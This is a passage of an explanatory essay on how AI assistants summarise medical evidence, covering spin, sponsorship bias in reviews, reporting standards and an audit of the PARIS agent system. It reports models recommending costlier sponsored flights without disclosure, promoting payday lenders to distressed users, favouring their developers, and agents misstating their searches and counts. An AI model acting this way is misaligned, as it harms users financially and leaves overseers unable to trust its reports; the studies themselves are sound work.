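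The effect of the accuracy prompt is harder to dismiss. It nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested with it, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Most of the newer models also generalised more than the older ones. The researchers suggest that human raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers during training, which teaches models to drop qualifications.

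### Do models repeat the spin they read?

AI assistants often see only a paper's abstract, which may already contain spin. About 60% of randomised trials that found no significant effect on their main outcome have spin in the abstract. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017) found a high level of spin in 30% of such trials' abstracts, where, for instance, the conclusion expressed no uncertainty or recommended the treatment.

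*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had prepared for their cancer experiment. On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, while the clinicians rated it 0.71 points higher. Every model was more affected than the clinicians were.

Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts differ from the spun ones in content as well as tone. In one pair, on screening for cervical cancer, the spun version gives a favourable result for a subgroup of women, while the rewritten one gives the overall result, which was not significant. A reader who has only the abstract should rate the two differently. The clinicians may have discounted the subgroup result because they knew how often such results mislead, and a model that doesn't discount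 it lacks the caution an expert would apply.

The models could often recognise spin when asked about it directly. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, but it still rated spun abstracts more favourably. The spin also persisted when the models simplified the abstracts to a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then judged the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial from summaries of spun abstracts than from summaries of abstracts rewritten without spin. No people rated these summaries, so the effect on human readers is unknown.

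Asking a model to look for spin before judging the benefit reduced the gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. It helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, where a model had produced the versions without spin. These results and the failure of the accuracy prompt suggest that a specific check is more useful than a general instruction to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee collected their latest summaries in March 2025, and the newest models that Yun and colleagues tested date from about the same time, so the size of these effects could be quite different in current models.

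### Checking the step from results to conclusion

A methods report describes how an assistant found and selected its evidence, but it doesn't constrain the sentence most users will remember. An assistant could find all ten trials of the herbal extract, describe every search and exclusion accurately, and open its answer with "the extract shortens colds". Across all 2,000 patients, colds were 2.4 hours shorter with the extract, but the whole difference came from the four trials without a placebo.

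This fault is easier to catch than a missing trial, because the answer itself contains the evidence against the sentence. A rater could check whether the main conclusion matches the result it rests on in who took part, what the treatment was compared with, which outcome the researchers measured and how large the difference was. For the extract, "shortens colds" would fail on the comparison and the size. The rater would also need to check the full text of at least the most important source, because a faithful summary of a spun abstract would still match the abstract.

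## Do sponsors change a review's conclusions when its methods are standard?

Spin may be accidental, but it can also serve the review's sponsor. A drug company that funds a review of its own product could influence the numbers, through the choice of trials and outcomes, or the conclusion the reviewers draw from them. Standard methods restrict influence on the numbers much more than influence on the conclusion.

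The best-known early study can't separate the effect of sponsorship from the effect of review methods. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with links to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful. The 88 is almost certainly an odds ratio, since a probability ratio that large would mean that at most one review by unaffiliated authors reached that conclusion. Very few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so most authors were free to choose which evidence to include.

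### Similar numbers, different conclusions

Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, matched Cochrane reviews with journal meta-analyses of the same drugs for the same disease. Drug companies had supported the journal meta-analysis in eight of the 24 pairs. Seven of these eight meta-analyses drew a conclusion, and all seven recommended the experimental drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated effects were similar on average (P = 0.64).

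The differences within pairs varied around that average more than chance would explain (P = 0.004), partly because the two reviews in a pair often included different trials. Cost accounts for some of the Cochrane reviews' caution. Seven of the eight cited the experimental drug's higher price as a problem, while none of the company-supported reviews did. But six of the Cochrane reviews also expressed reservations about the trials or their findings.

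Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, studied 124 meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs. They called a result favourable if it was statistically significant in favour of the drug. The counts in the last column are calculated from published ratios.

| | Financial ties to one drug company (49) | All others (75) |
|---|---|---|
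| Favourable results | 27 (55%) | 49 (65%) |
| Favourable conclusions | 45 (92%) | 55 (73%) |

At least 18 of the 49 therefore reached a favourable conclusion without a favourable result. Some of these conclusions may have been fair, for instance if a drug worked as well as its rival and had fewer side effects. But that could also be true of the other 75, where the gap between results and conclusions was much smaller. After adjustment for the quality of the methods, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 5.11 times as high with ties to one company (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 16.92).

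One researcher who knew about the financial ties did most of the rating. A response in the BMJ, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), objects that this could have biased the judgement of which conclusions were favourable. A second rater, who did not know about the ties, checked 24 of the meta-analyses, and the two raters' agreement on the conclusions had a kappa of 0.60. The journal's editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, accepted these weaknesses but considered the main findings likely to be robust.

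The difference is largest when the manufacturer's employees are among the authors. In *Meta-analyses with industry involvement are massively published and report no caveats*, Ebrahim, Bance and colleagues (2015) looked for negative statements about the drug in the concluding sentences of the abstracts of 185 antidepressant meta-analyses. They found such statements in 1 of the 54 meta-analyses with an employee author and in 57 of the other 131 (44%). Mad in America's *Massive Number of Antidepressant Meta-Analyses Biased By Industry* adds that half of the 38 without any industry ties had a negative conclusion. If that means 19, then about 38 of the 93 with looser ties, such as grants or speaker's fees, also had one (41%), and most of the difference would come from the meta-analyses with employee authors. The study didn't check whether each meta-analysis's results called for a caveat.

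*Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019), a Cochrane review of ten studies, pooled seven of them and found that reviews with financial conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as reviews without them (risk ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). It found no difference in results, but that finding rests on only two studies, one by Jørgensen and one by Yank. Yank's confidence interval is compatible with conflicted reviews having favourable results anywhere from 38% less often to 14% more often. The evidence that sponsorship affects conclusions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does not affect results.

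Sponsored and independent reviews can differ in their numerical results in individual cases. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a 2001 meta-analysis, supported by Merck, that found no increased risk of arterial thrombosis with the company's painkiller rofecoxib. An independent meta-analysis found an increased risk, which was already apparent in publications available to the first team. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because of thromboses. More recently, *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* linked industry payments to more favourable results, but it covered many different interventions, so the link could reflect what companies choose to fund.

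### What standard methods leave open

A sponsor can influence a review before the search begins, by choosing the question. The manufacturer of the herbal extract, for example, could fund only the narrow comparison with no treatment. One company-supported review of the asthma drug salmeterol included only studies the company had carried out. Stating that restriction in a protocol would make it visible but wouldn't prevent it.

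The choice of outcomes can also affect a review's conclusions. In another pair of asthma reviews, the company-supported one reported that blood levels of the hormone cortisol favoured the company's drug, but the Cochrane authors considered this an unreliable measure of harm. For the arthritis drug celecoxib, the Cochrane reviewers warned, based on 12-month results from one trial, that its short-term advantage on stomach ulcers might not last, while the company-supported review gave no such warning.

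A company also has data that others can't get. The company-supported asthma team could use individual patients' records, while the Cochrane team asked the trials' authors for further data and received none. A review of the antidepressant paroxetine included 20 trials available only as "data on file" and omitted 12 that clearly met its own criteria. Better reporting would reveal the omissions, but outsiders still couldn't check the trials that were only on file.

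Authors can phrase their interpretation of the same evidence differently. Both reviews of the schizophrenia drug amisulpride included a funnel plot, a chart that can suggest whether small trials with poor results are missing, and both teams noted signs of a problem. The Cochrane reviewers advised readers to treat the result with caution. The company-supported team dismissed the signs because the manufacturer said it had done no further studies.

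Finally, a company can decide not to publish a review. If it commissions reviews of four products and publishes only the two with favourable results, the pair would mislead readers even if each review were flawless. Public protocols would reveal the other two reviews only if the company had registered them. The studies by Jørgensen, Yank and Ebrahim all started from published work, so they can't show how often this happens.

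### Could topic or quality explain the link?

Companies may fund reviews mostly of drugs that work, or hire teams with weaker methods. Either could produce an association between sponsorship and favourable conclusions even if the companies did not influence the authors. Hansen and colleagues rated eight of their ten studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of this kind of confounding.

Both reviews in each of Jørgensen's pairs covered the same drugs, which largely rules out topic as an explanation for their different conclusions. Quality could still explain the difference, since the company-supported reviews had worse methods than the Cochrane ones. The sample also included nine journal meta-analyses that declared no source of support. These had many of the same weaknesses, yet only two of the nine recommended the experimental drug without reservations, compared with all seven company-supported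 reviews. Poor methods alone therefore seem an unlikely explanation, although the numbers are small and the drugs differed.

Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks provide another test, because competing industries funded some of them. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that 18 of 22 reviews by authors with food-industry conflicts reached favourable conclusions about the drinks' effect on weight. The other four, funded by competitors of the sweetener industry, were all unfavourable. If the topic alone explained the conclusions, they shouldn't differ according to the funder's interest.

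Other findings are weaker or suggest different causes. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* matched reviews less closely and found that 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* found favourable conclusions in six of eight cases where authors declared a financial interest and ten of 32 where they declared none. But clinicians also reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as authors from public health and epidemiology (63% and 32%), so an author's profession may also affect the conclusions.

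Review teams can also disagree when no sponsor is involved. In one of Jørgensen's pairs without industry support, both reviews included the same trials of stroke prevention in patients with an irregular heartbeat. One strongly supported warfarin and the other strongly favoured antiplatelet drugs, because the authors weighed benefits and harms differently. A company could therefore choose a sympathetic team without ever asking it to change the text. The effect on readers would be much the same as if the company had interfered, but a rule against interference wouldn't prevent it.

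None of these studies compared reviews that used the same protocol, search and analysis and differed only in who funded them. The claim that sponsorship affects conclusions even when the methods are standard is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one because the standards include little guidance on how to word a conclusion.

### Disclosure and Cochrane's rules

The usual remedy is to disclose funding and conflicts of interest, but many authors still don't. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* examined 29 meta-analyses from leading journals in 2017 and 2018, and 13 gave no funding source. In Yank's sample, at least 17 of the 49 ties to a single company were missing from the meta-analysis itself and appeared only in the journal supplement or in the authors' earlier papers.

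Disclosure also doesn't seem to make authors more cautious. The seven unreserved recommendations in Jørgensen's sample all came from reviews with identifiable industry support. Yank and colleagues point out that journals had published papers whose conclusions contradicted their own results, so editors and peer reviewers may not correct such conclusions either. Appraisal tools give little help. Lundh, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review finds that appraisal tools for medical research studies address conflicts*, describe the tools' treatment of conflicts as superficial, and AMSTAR 2 doesn't count undeclared interests as a critical flaw. Disclosure could still help readers to discount a conclusion, but these studies examined documents and did not test readers.

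Cochrane goes further and excludes some interested parties. After a debate between 2003 and 2005, it prohibited commercial sponsorship of its reviews. A policy announced in 2020 also requires the first and last authors, and at least two-thirds of the team, to have no relevant financial conflicts. These rules can't remove a company's influence over the trials that a review includes. Cochrane's more cautious conclusions don't prove that the rules work, because Cochrane also has stricter methods and editing.

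### Commercial interests in AI answers

An AI assistant may have a developer, an operator that offers it to customers, and advertisers, all with an interest in what it recommends. Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments by Wu and colleagues on how models behave when their operator has a sponsor. Wu and colleagues had found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price. The model's instructions said that it worked for a travel site that had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

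Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and two OpenAI models did so in 53%. When users named the cheaper airline, the open models still mentioned the sponsored one 42% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. In another test, the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, and both OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with users in financial distress.

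A short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation reduced the rate for flights to 1% in the open models and zero in the OpenAI ones. The table presents the prices first, much as a review reports its results before its conclusion. The researchers wrote the operator's instructions themselves, and both OpenAI models were old, so these rates don't describe the adverts in ChatGPT. The rates also depend heavily on the software, and the rate for flights appeared to be 4.7% before the researchers fixed a scoring error.

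A model may also favour its developer without any instruction from an operator. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, registered their plan in advance and asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was. The analysis adjusted for the model, the story, the prompt and the judge, so a model that answered favourably about every company wouldn't count as partial. A partiality of 1 would mean a four-point gap, with answers about the developer scoring 5 and answers about its rivals scoring 1.

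| Developer | Partiality (95% confidence interval) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.04 |

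The first four differ clearly from zero, but the effects are small enough that a user would be unlikely to notice them in a single conversation. The researchers chose the stories that the models discussed, so the bias lay in the interpretation and not in the search. Bias in drug reviews also seems to lie mostly in interpretation. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least biased. That may be progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether developers had caused this behaviour deliberately, by accident, or not at all.

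*Value Leakage* (2026) found similar favouritism in Claude and GPT models and the opposite in Gemini, but the size of the effect depended strongly on how the researchers phrased the question. In programming, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that six of ten models with an affiliated provider chose its services significantly more often than a matched baseline. Users may not notice this favouritism. In a study in *The Invisible Hand* (2025), 87% of participants did not directly spot that a model had swapped the service in their code for another.

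Ordinary shopping advice is harder to interpret. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,536 responses to product questions. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The systems therefore differ in how strongly they endorse products, but these figures don't show that anyone paid for the endorsements. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a single answer is weak evidence about bias.

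These studies cover flights, code, shopping and company news. None tested whether a deep research system finds or omits different studies when its developer or an advertiser has an interest in the answer. This would be easier to test with a machine than with human reviewers, because researchers could keep everything except the sponsor the same. They could give an assistant the ten herbal extract trials 200 times and name the manufacturer as an advertiser in a random half of the runs. If it recommended the extract in 60 of those 100 runs and in 35 of the other 100, neither the topic nor the quality of the methods could explain the gap.

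## What do current rules ask of AI, and how much suits an everyday answer?

Organisations that publish systematic reviews now have rules for reviewers who use AI. These rules apply to a review's human authors, not to an assistant that answers a question on its own, but they are a good guide to what experienced reviewers want to know about an AI tool before they trust its work.

### What reviewers report about AI

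PRISMA 2020 predates ChatGPT, but three of its items already call for details of any automation tools used to select studies, collect data or assess risk of bias. The items themselves don't mention prompts, model versions or error rates.

A newer set of recommendations, RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), covers more of this. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, report that the team began with an online survey, posted a first version in September 2024 and added more than 30 authors. RAISE now consists of three papers: one on good practice, one on building and evaluating tools, and one on choosing and using them. Thomas and Hair call the 2025 release the second version and say the team has updated it twice since, while UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)* dates a third version to 13 March 2026.

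In late 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the health research organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint statement that applies RAISE to their own authors. Under the statement (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025), authors can use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is, but they don't generally need to declare help with spelling or grammar.

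The table lists what authors should report, and whether an everyday assistant could supply the same information.

| What authors report | Could an assistant supply it? |
|---|---|
| The tool's name, version and date of use | Yes, if the software records which model answered |
| What the tool did, and at which stages | Yes, though the answer is usually "everything" |
| Why the tool is sound enough for this review | Only if the developer has measured its errors on similar questions |
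| Their own interests in the tool, and who funded it | Yes, for the developer, the operator and any sponsor |
| The tool's limitations and their likely effect | In general terms, but rarely for the question at hand |

Under the first duty in the joint statement, authors remain accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. This duty is harder to transfer to an everyday answer, which has no such author because the user didn't choose the methods and the developer normally never sees the result.

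The four organisations also call on developers to follow RAISE by publishing how their tools work, how they tested them and where the tools fail. This is a request, and a company that sells a general-purpose assistant may not consider its product an evidence synthesis tool.

### Deciding whether to hand a task to AI

Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* presents a framework from RAISE for deciding whether to trust a tool with part of a review. Reviewers consider the tool's purpose, its training and testing data, its measured performance, their own ability to use it, and its legal terms. They then proceed, proceed with extra safeguards, or stop. Reasons to stop include no published validation in a relevant context and no way to audit the outputs.

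Suppose a review team wants a deep research system to choose the trials for a review of the herbal extract. The team would probably find no test of the system on trials of herbal medicines, and tests on other topics show that such systems miss many relevant studies. The team shouldn't let the system choose the trials alone, but could use it to suggest some if a librarian also searched the databases. Someone who asks an everyday assistant about the extract also leaves the choice of trials to an AI, usually without considering whether it has been tested or what it might miss.

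The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of performance. Flemyng and Lenkewitz say that the field has no consensus on one, although an evaluation of screening tools attributes a 99% recall requirement to Cochrane. Cochrane has said that there is no agreement on how correct a synthesis should be, even when only humans work on it, or on whether the standard should differ between types of synthesis. Developers therefore have no agreed limit on how many studies an everyday answer can miss.

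### A checklist that PRISMA refused to endorse

*Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a checklist called PRISMA-trAIce for reviewers who use AI as a tool. Reviewers would report the full prompts, the settings that affect the output, how people checked the AI's work and what proportion they checked. An adapted flow diagram separates exclusions made by AI from those made by people. The paper says the checklist has 14 items, but its table lists 17.

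Holst's team, from an institute of aircraft production technology in Hamburg, took relevant items from existing guidelines on AI research and fitted them to the structure of PRISMA 2020. It didn't hold a formal consensus process, which it argued could take years and produce a guideline for technology that was already out of date. Instead, it proposed to keep its checklist on GitHub and revise it every year.

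The PRISMA Executive, which oversees the official guideline and its extensions, declined to endorse the checklist. In their letter *PRISMA-trAIce*, dated 18 August 2026, Moher, Page and colleagues explained that the developers had not followed the Executive's procedures and had given very little information on how they selected the items. They wrote that the PRISMA name is a sign to users that a guideline was developed with appropriate and rigorous methods. They also worried that authors wouldn't know how to use the checklist alongside PRISMA 2020.

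The letter's authors agree that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI, and they don't identify any checklist item as wrong. They object to how the checklist was made and what it is called. Their objection to the name is fair, but the argument about speed also has some support. PRISMA-AI, a separate project for reviews that study AI interventions, was announced in 2022, and PRISMA still listed it as under development in April 2026.

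Moher and colleagues say that official guidance on AI tools will appear "soon" on the PRISMA website. In April the site still referred to PRISMA 2020, and none of the five extensions it listed as under development covered AI as a review tool. Some websites describe a finished "PRISMA 2026", but the Executive's letter shows that no such update existed in August.

The US National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care* set standards for systematic reviews in 2011, and a committee is now updating them. The committee's remit includes the appropriate use and human oversight of AI. It held a session on *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* on 1 May 2026 and doesn't appear to have published its report yet. Thomas and Hair have asked the committee to adopt the main expectations in RAISE.

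### Five levels of disclosure

Zabaleta and Lin (2026) published another proposal, *PRISMA-LLM*, in September, less than a month after the Executive's letter. They state that it is not an official extension and has not yet gone through formal consensus or user testing.

PRISMA-LLM has three layers. The first is a checklist of 16 items for every review that uses a language model. It covers the system, its inputs and prompts, human checks, errors and the materials others would need to repeat the work. Authors also report how many records AI and people each processed, and any important configurations they tried and rejected.

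The second layer adds detail according to how complicated the workflow is. Each level includes everything in the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Example | Extra details |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off-the-shelf software | A reviewer uses a commercial screening tool | Product, version, settings, whether anyone has validated it |
| 2. Prompts only | A reviewer gives abstracts to a chatbot | Model, prompts, number of repetitions |
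| 3. Structured workflow | Several prompts vote on each abstract | Examples, scoring rules, how the votes become decisions |
| 4. Retrieval, adapted model or single agent | One agent searches and reads | Sources, document handling, the agent's actions and failures |
| 5. Several agents | One agent searches, another screens, a third writes | Roles, handovers, how agents resolve conflicts, logs across agents |

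The third layer concerns evaluation. Authors should provide stronger evidence that the system works if its output can change which studies a review includes or what the review concludes. The same applies if few people check the output, if the system is proprietary or changes over time, or if errors are hard to trace or reverse. A simple tool that rejects records by itself may need more testing than five agents that only edit the wording.

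The levels could be awkward to apply to deep research systems. The developer would describe the system at level 4 or 5, but a reviewer who uses it through a website might call it off-the-shelf software and report it at level 1. The reviewer may be unable to report more, because the website may not show what the agents did. The third layer is more useful here. An everyday answer meets most of its conditions, since the system chooses the evidence, usually without human checks, and the user can't easily reconstruct the system's decisions.

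Zabaleta and Lin based the levels partly on 888 papers about automating reviews, published up to June 2025. Among papers since 2023 that used software products, 38.0% reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of papers that used language models. The share reporting no evaluation was 44.4% where software was the only method, 13.4% for simple prompts, 1.7% for structured workflows and zero for retrieval, adapted models and agents.

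These figures don't prove that the software went untested, because the developer may have published an evaluation elsewhere. Papers on complex workflows were often about building them, so their authors had more reason to report tests. The pattern also reflects what authors have tended to report, which may not be what readers need. Someone relying on a commercial tool probably needs its error rate more than most, but papers involving commercial tools most often lacked one.

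Even among 118 language-model papers with only positive overall assessments, 52% mentioned a reliability or performance requirement that the system had not met. A tool that saves reviewers a lot of time can still be unfit for use without them.

### What authors disclose in practice

In *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure*, published in February 2026, Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues examined how authors reported their use of AI in 188 systematic reviews that had a dedicated statement on it. In 92% of the reviews, authors used AI or other automation tools for writing. The researchers judged that authors did too little to share their prompts and describe how people had checked the output.

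Journal forms may partly explain this, because questions about writing will mostly get answers about writing. About 70% of the reviews appeared in journals that Elsevier published or supported, so the results may partly reflect one publisher's practices.

Under the joint statement, authors should also describe in the protocol how they plan to use AI. Only 42% of the 188 reviews referred to a protocol registered in advance, so readers of the rest couldn't easily check whether the authors had chosen the tool before or after seeing its output.

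Every review in the sample had an AI statement, so the study can't show how many authors use AI without disclosing it. It does show that a statement may contain little information. A sentence under an AI answer such as "AI can make mistakes" is also a disclosure, but it doesn't help the reader find one.

### What rapid reviews leave out

An AI system can't follow every step of a systematic review for an everyday answer, but many human reviewers can't follow every step either. In a rapid review, reviewers simplify or omit some steps to meet a deadline, and should say which. They might search fewer databases or have one person screen the abstracts.

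Single screening has a measurable cost. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, in line with the trial of Cochrane Crowd volunteers. They suggest that AI could act as the second screener in a rapid review. If the person misses a share $p$ and the model a share $q$, with a correlation of $r$ between their mistakes, both miss

$$pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

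With $p = 0.13$ and $q = 0.10$, this is 1.3% if the mistakes are independent and 6.3% if their correlation is 0.5. Either would be clearly better than 13%, as long as the team keeps every study that either screener accepts.

A missed study doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. Missed studies changed it in three of the seven screenings that Waffenschmidt and colleagues could check, all three done by a single person. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. A small average effect can also hide a serious error. Using only published trials changed estimates modestly on average, but it made an uncertain result on ovarian cancer look significant.

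The herbal extract example shows why it matters which studies are missing. If a team with all ten trials accidentally left out one of the larger ones, the estimated average benefit would rise from 2.4 hours to 2.8, too little to change anyone's conclusion. The web search missed all six larger trials because they had received no press coverage, and the estimate rose to a full day. A rapid review that searches a medical database may miss studies in a less one-sided way than an assistant that relies on highly ranked web results.

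Rapid reviews don't provide a ready-made template. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews* lists a PRISMA extension for them that dates from 2015 and is still unfinished. The National Academies committee is also considering whether its standards suit rapid reviews. However, an assistant could already copy the useful practice of naming the shortcuts taken in a review.

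### Three levels of report

An assistant could match the length of its report to the question. The levels below are a sketch that combines the practices described so far.

| | Quick factual answer | Researched answer | Full synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | One good source settles the question | A missed source could change the answer | Someone will base a guideline or policy on it |
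| Plan | None | Eligibility rule, stored before the search | Full protocol with a timestamp |
| Search | Source and date | Where the system searched, and what it left out | Every query, with its source, date and limits |
| Selection | None | Results seen, opened and used, and the closest exclusions | Flow diagram and list of exclusions |
| Strength of the evidence | Type of source | Design, size, funding and main flaw of the key studies | Risk of bias for each result, and overall certainty |
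| Details of the AI | Model name | Model name and known error rates | Everything in the joint statement |
| Responsible person | None | None | A named author who has checked the work |

The choice between the first two levels shouldn't depend on how short the question is. "How many items does PRISMA 2020 have?" needs a link to the guideline. "Does this extract shorten colds?" is just as short, but it needs the second level because a single missing trial could change the answer. Developers could let users ask for a higher level and show them which level they are getting.

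For the search in the earlier example, the note with a researched answer might read as follows.

> This answer comes from six web searches on 7 October 2026. They did not cover a medical database or a trial register, so larger trials may be missing. Of 46 different results, the assistant opened 12 and used five, which describe four trials. Each trial had 50 patients and no placebo, so patients' expectations may explain the benefit. The assistant left out a trial of 300 patients because its summary mentioned "upper respiratory symptoms" rather than colds.

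The remaining details could go in a linked file.

### Cost, unread detail and borrowed authority

The first objection to such reports is the extra work they require. Much of the middle level takes little work, because the software already has the queries, dates and counts. Describing the main flaw of each key study takes more, since the model has to read the methods section. Searching a trial register also takes extra time, but that time improves the search itself. A system that skips the register can still report the omission in a few words.

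A full synthesis, by contrast, needs a person to check it. Few people would pay for that to answer a question about colds, and they shouldn't have to.

The second objection is that nobody will read the details. PRISMA 2020 and the PRISMA-LLM checklist together have 43 items. At 20 words each, they would add 860 words to an answer that might be only 200 words long. Flemyng and colleagues allow human authors to move extensive details to supplementary material, and an assistant could do the same with a linked file. The note above is about 75 words long, and the limitation most likely to change the answer comes near the start. Raters might not read even that much, but the linked file would be useful even if only one researcher in a thousand opened it to look for errors.

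The objection about borrowed authority is more serious. Moher and colleagues point out that the PRISMA name conveys rigorous methods as well as relevance. A flow diagram under an AI answer could have the same effect. A reader might assume that two people had screened the records and someone had checked the result, when one model had done everything in four minutes. The format might then make a poor answer more convincing.

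Using an official checklist wouldn't remove this risk. PARIS, the record-keeping review system described earlier, still made decisions it didn't record. Developers could reduce the risk by reserving the PRISMA name and the words "systematic review" for the full synthesis. A researched answer is often closer to a summary, and one of Thomas and Hair's slides is headed "Summarisation is not synthesis". The answer's note should be in plain sentences and state the gaps in the search before the number of sources.

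## Can an AI system's own account of its search be trusted?

A methods note under an AI answer helps readers only if it is true. The model usually writes this note after the search. The software writes a retrieval log, adding an entry whenever it sends a query or fetches a page, so readers can check the note against the log.

Suppose the assistant ends its answer about the herbal extract with "I searched PubMed and a trial register, screened 46 results against my criteria and read 12 studies in full." The log of the same run might look like this.

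| The model's statement | Entries in the log |
|---|---|
| "I searched PubMed and a trial register" | Six queries to a web search engine, one containing the word "PubMed", and none to either database |
| "screened 46 results against my criteria" | 46 different results, 15 page requests, and a reason for rejecting only nine of the other 31 |
| "read 12 studies in full" | 12 pages fetched, with the text of four cut off partway |

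An AI system's account of its search can sound convincing whether or not the system took the steps it describes, because a language model can imitate the way reviewers describe real searches. On a long run, the software may also have removed the early steps from the text the model can see, so the model has to guess what they were.

### The PARIS audit

PARIS, the review system that keeps records of its decisions, falls between these two kinds of account. A conductor agent assigns each stage of a review to one of 15 specialised agents, which must save its work in files before the next stage begins. The files include the queries and the decisions on individual papers, but language models write most of these files. Cruz and colleagues had PARIS carry out two reviews in October 2026 and then compared the files.

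One review, on AI tools for systematic reviews, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its files gave four different numbers of included papers.

| File | Included papers |
|---|---|
| Screening agent's summary | 114 |
| Screening agent's table of papers by theme | 117 |
| Decision log | 125 |
| Dataset used for the rest of the review | 123 |

The decision log covers 133 papers, of which the system accepted 125. When another agent built the dataset, it lost two accepted papers and one rejected paper and added a duplicate, leaving 131 records and 123 included papers. The counts in a flow diagram drawn from the dataset would still have added up. An internal reviewer agent had instructions to check the counts against the decision log, but it caught none of the discrepancies and recommended accepting the manuscript with minor revisions.

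The search had larger problems. For most queries to OpenAlex, the search agent captured only the first five or six records because its web tool cut off the results. It also discarded off-topic records without logging them, so the final inclusion rate of 94% makes the search look far more precise than it was. Nobody can correct the figure because the number of discarded records is unknown. The search agent also stored its own one-sentence paraphrases, with a median length of 68 characters, in the field for abstracts, and the screening agent judged the papers on those.

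The other review, on AI chatbots and university students' learning, used Claude Opus 5.5. PARIS is supposed to stop at three points for a person to decide, the first of which concerns borderline papers. Here the researcher handed those decisions back to the conductor, at one point telling it to "decide yourself". The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule, decided on 72 borderline papers and overruled the screening agent on 15 of them. It recorded a reason for each decision and noted that the researcher had delegated the task. But PARIS doesn't distinguish delegated decisions from human ones, so a report could truthfully mention a human checkpoint even if no person had decided on any of the papers.

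In the chatbot review, the conductor recomputed the counts from the decision logs at every step, and they stayed the same across the screening files. This is encouraging, but the two reviews also used different models, so the consistency may not be due to recomputing alone. Recomputing also doesn't resolve differences in what to count. One agent counted 13 studies of chatbots from before large language models and others counted 19, because they defined the category differently.

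Cruz and colleagues rate PARIS as fully supporting eight of the 27 PRISMA items, partly supporting 11 and not supporting the other eight. The search strategy and study selection have full support, while risk of bias and certainty have none. Cruz and colleagues based these ratings on the agents' instructions, not on what the agents did. The rating for study selection assumes that every excluded record has a stated reason, but the first review gave none for its off-topic records.

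Outsiders can't yet check the audit, because the researchers haven't released the files. According to the paper, the model that conducted the chatbot review also wrote the description of it. The reported failures are more credible than the reported successes, since researchers have little reason to invent faults in their own system. The researchers advise other teams to audit the files, not the summaries, and to recompute every number a model has written.

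### How often agents misreport their work

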